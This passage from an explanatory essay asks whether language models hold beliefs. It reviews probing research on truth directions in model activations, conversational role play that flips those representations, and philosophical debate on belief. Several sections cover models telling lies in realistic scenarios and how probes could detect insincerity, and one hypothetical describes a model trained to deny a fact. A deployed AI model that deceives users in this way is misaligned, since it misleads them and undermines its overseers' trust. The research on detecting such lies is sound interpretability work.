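| Canberra is not in Australia (false) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Bürger and colleagues found that models from the Llama and Gemma families represent truth along two directions in their internal states. The general direction indicates truth in both affirmative and negated statements, while the other reverses when a statement is negated. Training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't separate the two, since both indicate truth there. If the probe adds them up and the reversing direction is stronger, it gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. If they were equally strong, negated statements would all score zero and the probe would do no better than chance. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements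 lets researchers find the general direction, which also worked for sentences with "and" and "or" that were not in the training data. The resulting classifier correctly labelled about 94 per cent of simple statements, and did about as well at catching lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

Friedman and Duede doubt that a pair of truth directions resembles belief, because a person is unlikely to have a whole dimension of truth that they seldom use. But the polarity-sensitive direction's sign depends on whether a statement would be true without the "not", so it is positive for both "Canberra is in Australia" and "Canberra is not in Australia". A natural interpretation is that a system could judge the second sentence by first judging whether Canberra is in Australia and then reversing the result. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a similar process for "A and B", because Marks and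 Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers for logically more complex sentences.

### Truth directions in context

A statement's position along a truth direction also depends on the text before it. Some of this dependence is what belief requires, since someone who reads that four children are playing in water should become more confident that the children are wet. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested pairs of premises and statements like this one on four models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but their outputs also often shifted after premises that should have made no difference, including unrelated sentences and strings of random characters.

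The researchers also moved the representation of a premise along the truth direction and checked where the conclusion's representation then fell along it. The results suggest that the direction plays a part in how the models draw inferences. Affecting inferences is closer to the role of a belief than changing a "True" to a "False" is, because beliefs are supposed to affect other beliefs.

Longer conversations can reverse how a model internally represents the factuality of some statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions. They included prompts in which the user declared an "opposite day" and wanted every answer reversed, so that the probe would not simply track which answer the model was expected to give.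 They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot praised the power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, while its ratings of general science answers hardly changed. The accuracy of the model's own answers followed the same pattern, falling from 78 per cent to zero on the conversation's topic but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

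The model might have changed its mind, or taken on a character with different opinions. Lampinen and colleagues favour role play as the explanation. When they gave the model a script in which two copies of a chatbot argued about whether they were conscious, the ratings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories, where the pretence was explicit, had much less effect. Steering along a direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Someone who attributes beliefs to personas may think each character has its own. But a probe that follows the character can't show what the model would say out of character, so in such conversations it adds little to the model's words.

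### A test of all four conditions

In July 2026, Mendozza and Søgaard applied Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to several language models in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They used linear probes, with controls, on both the main stream of activations that runs through the layers and single attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Large models met the accuracy condition well. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Earlier, Friedman and Duede had cited Goldstein and Levinstein's view that the evidence on use was unclear. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. This fits the lesson from negation that probes trained on narrow data generalize poorly. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention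 heads.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, such as a minimal functionalism on which a state is a belief if it plays the basic role of one. A model can meet that standard with only moderate coherence, since people aren't fully coherent either. The result is weaker evidence that models have beliefs if beliefs require sentence-like mental representations, because a direction can separate true statements from false ones whatever format the model uses to represent them.

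### When a probe and a statement disagree

Suppose a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while a probe rates "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true. There are several possible explanations, and each predicts something different. The model may be insincere, the probe may be faulty, or different tasks may draw on different stores of information in the model. The right answer may also get lost in the final step from activations to words.

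| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Insincerity | The model answers "Canberra" once it has no reason to mislead, and its plans rely on Canberra even while it writes "Sydney" |
| A faulty probe | The probe fails on negated or reworded statements, or a classifier that sees only the text does just as well |
| Separate stores | The model relies on Canberra in some tasks and Sydney in others, with no reason to mislead anyone |
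| A fault in the final step | "Canberra" does well in the model's output probabilities, and a few worked examples are enough to bring it out |

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme disagreement between a model's answers and its internal states. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half had a small change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe of its internal states, trained on other forms of argument, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

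The model's output probabilities also contained the information. Before choosing a word, the network gives "yes" and "no" a score each, and under the study's settings it answers "yes" if the "yes" score is higher. Villuri and colleagues call the "yes" score minus the "no" score the margin. Suppose the margin is usually between 5 and 7 for valid conclusions and between 3 and 5 for invalid ones. The model will always answer "yes", because every margin is above zero, but an observer who set the threshold at 5 would classify nearly every conclusion correctly. In the experiment, the margin alone achieved an AUROC of 0.89, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

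Insincerity is a poor explanation because nothing in the task gave the model a reason to mislead, and the version with only pretraining already leaned heavily towards "yes". The model is more like Jack, who knows Beatrice Ogden as the person in apartment 23-H but can't say who lives there. It can use its information to answer one form of question but not another.

The probe was also imperfect evidence of logical judgement. When the researchers removed the premises, leaving no way to judge whether a conclusion followed, a probe still reached 0.82, apparently because many of the altered conclusions were implausible on their own. The premises mattered much more when the altered conclusion used the same words in different roles. In those cases, the probe reached 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them.

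The probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappeared in larger models. Its AUROC was higher by 0.076 in the smallest model, but by only 0.010 and 0.008 in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than a probe did. They conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

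Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap for facts in *Inside-Out*. They measured how much a model knows about a question by the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. If a question has two correct and three incorrect answers, there are six pairs, and a method that ranks five of them properly scores 0.83. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book. Scores from a probe showed on average 40 per cent more knowledge than the best scores from output probabilities, with a gap of 14 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

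A badly placed threshold between "yes" and "no" can't explain this gap, because the measure depends only on how the answers are ranked. But the researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, and used the output probabilities without any such training. Some of the extra knowledge could therefore be something the probe learned in training, such as which names are plausible authors. The evidence that the model itself has this knowledge would be stronger if steering it with the probe's direction made it produce the missing answers.

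Probes may be most useful when a model is confidently wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested 15 models on the half of each benchmark where they were most confident. On TruthfulQA, 39 per cent of these confident answers were wrong, and two kinds of probe detected the errors better than the models' own confidence did, by median AUROC margins of 0.18 and 0.30. The probes must have picked up something other than confidence, which could be a correct belief that the models failed to express or just a statement's resemblance to a popular misconception.

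None of these three comparisons gave the models a reason to lie. The lies that Bürger and colleagues detected are better evidence of insincerity, because the context led those models to state falsehoods. To establish that a particular model lied about Canberra, researchers would still want to see it treat Canberra as the capital elsewhere.

### Whether anyone needs to look inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a research programme much broader than probing for truth. It aims to explain what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing something. This requires knowing more than which concepts are active, since a model in which "Canberra" and "capital" are active could be representing that Canberra is the capital or that it isn't. It also requires knowing the system's attitude to the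 proposition, because a system that represents a war breaking out may believe that it has happened, want it to happen or merely suppose it.

Chalmers's main challenge is "thought logging", building a system that records a model's most relevant attitudes over time. For the travel task, a log might include a belief that Canberra is the capital, a goal of getting the traveller to a meeting, and a degree of belief of 0.9 that the morning flight will be on time. A truth probe does far less than this, since researchers have to supply the statement and the probe only rates it. The log would also have to cover beliefs that the model has but isn't currently using.

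The programme has a precedent in philosophers' attempts to work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only the stranger's behaviour. David Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, allowed every physical fact about the stranger, including what happens inside. Herrmann and Levinstein side with Lewis on language models, though for practical reasons. They argue that models offer little behaviour to interpret but complete access to their internal workings. In 2024 they wrote that models do not plan over long periods, but models now work as agents, which weakens the first point. The second applies only to people who have the model's weights, which companies often keep private.

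Friedman and Duede argue that access to a model's internal states can't replace studying its behaviour. A state in which a model merely accepts a proposition for practical purposes could satisfy all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. It could usually be true, fit with other such states, occur across subjects and guide what the model does. Acceptance differs from belief in how it responds when the stakes or the evidence change, and testing a probe on a fixed list of statements changes neither. Such a test would also miss fragmented beliefs, which show up only when someone compares different tasks.

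Friedman and Duede also worry that probes find whatever concepts researchers look for. When researchers probed a model that played Othello, the results depended heavily on whether they classified the pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. A probe for truth might similarly have found "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" instead. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying behaviour in many realistic settings and to use internal methods alongside it.

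A defender of probes could answer that researchers can vary the stakes and read the activations each time. If a model called furze safe in a crossword and dangerous beside a stable, while a well-tested probe gave the same rating in both contexts, that would suggest the model had changed only what it accepted. Friedman and Duede say that designing data for such a test is a separate research task. A defender who gives this answer also concedes much of their point, because the probe becomes informative only once someone has varied the context.

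Cappelen and Dever need internal evidence even less, since their case for ChatGPT's beliefs starts from the fact that it answers questions. On this approach, failing to find a truth direction in ChatGPT would be no more reason to deny that it has beliefs than failing to find one in a human brain would be to deny that people have them. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait until interpretability has succeeded before attributing any beliefs to a model. But we can infer other people's beliefs from their behaviour partly because nobody has trained them to give a particular answer to every question on a subject, as a language model can be trained to do.

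A developer could train a model to deny a fact in every language and wording, and to plan as if it were false. If the training was thorough enough, the model's answers and actions would show no trace of the fact. A probe might still find it in the model's activations, and steering might make the model use it again. Representationalists could then argue that the model had believed the fact all along, whereas someone who defines belief by behaviour would say that the model had lost the belief and steering had restored it.
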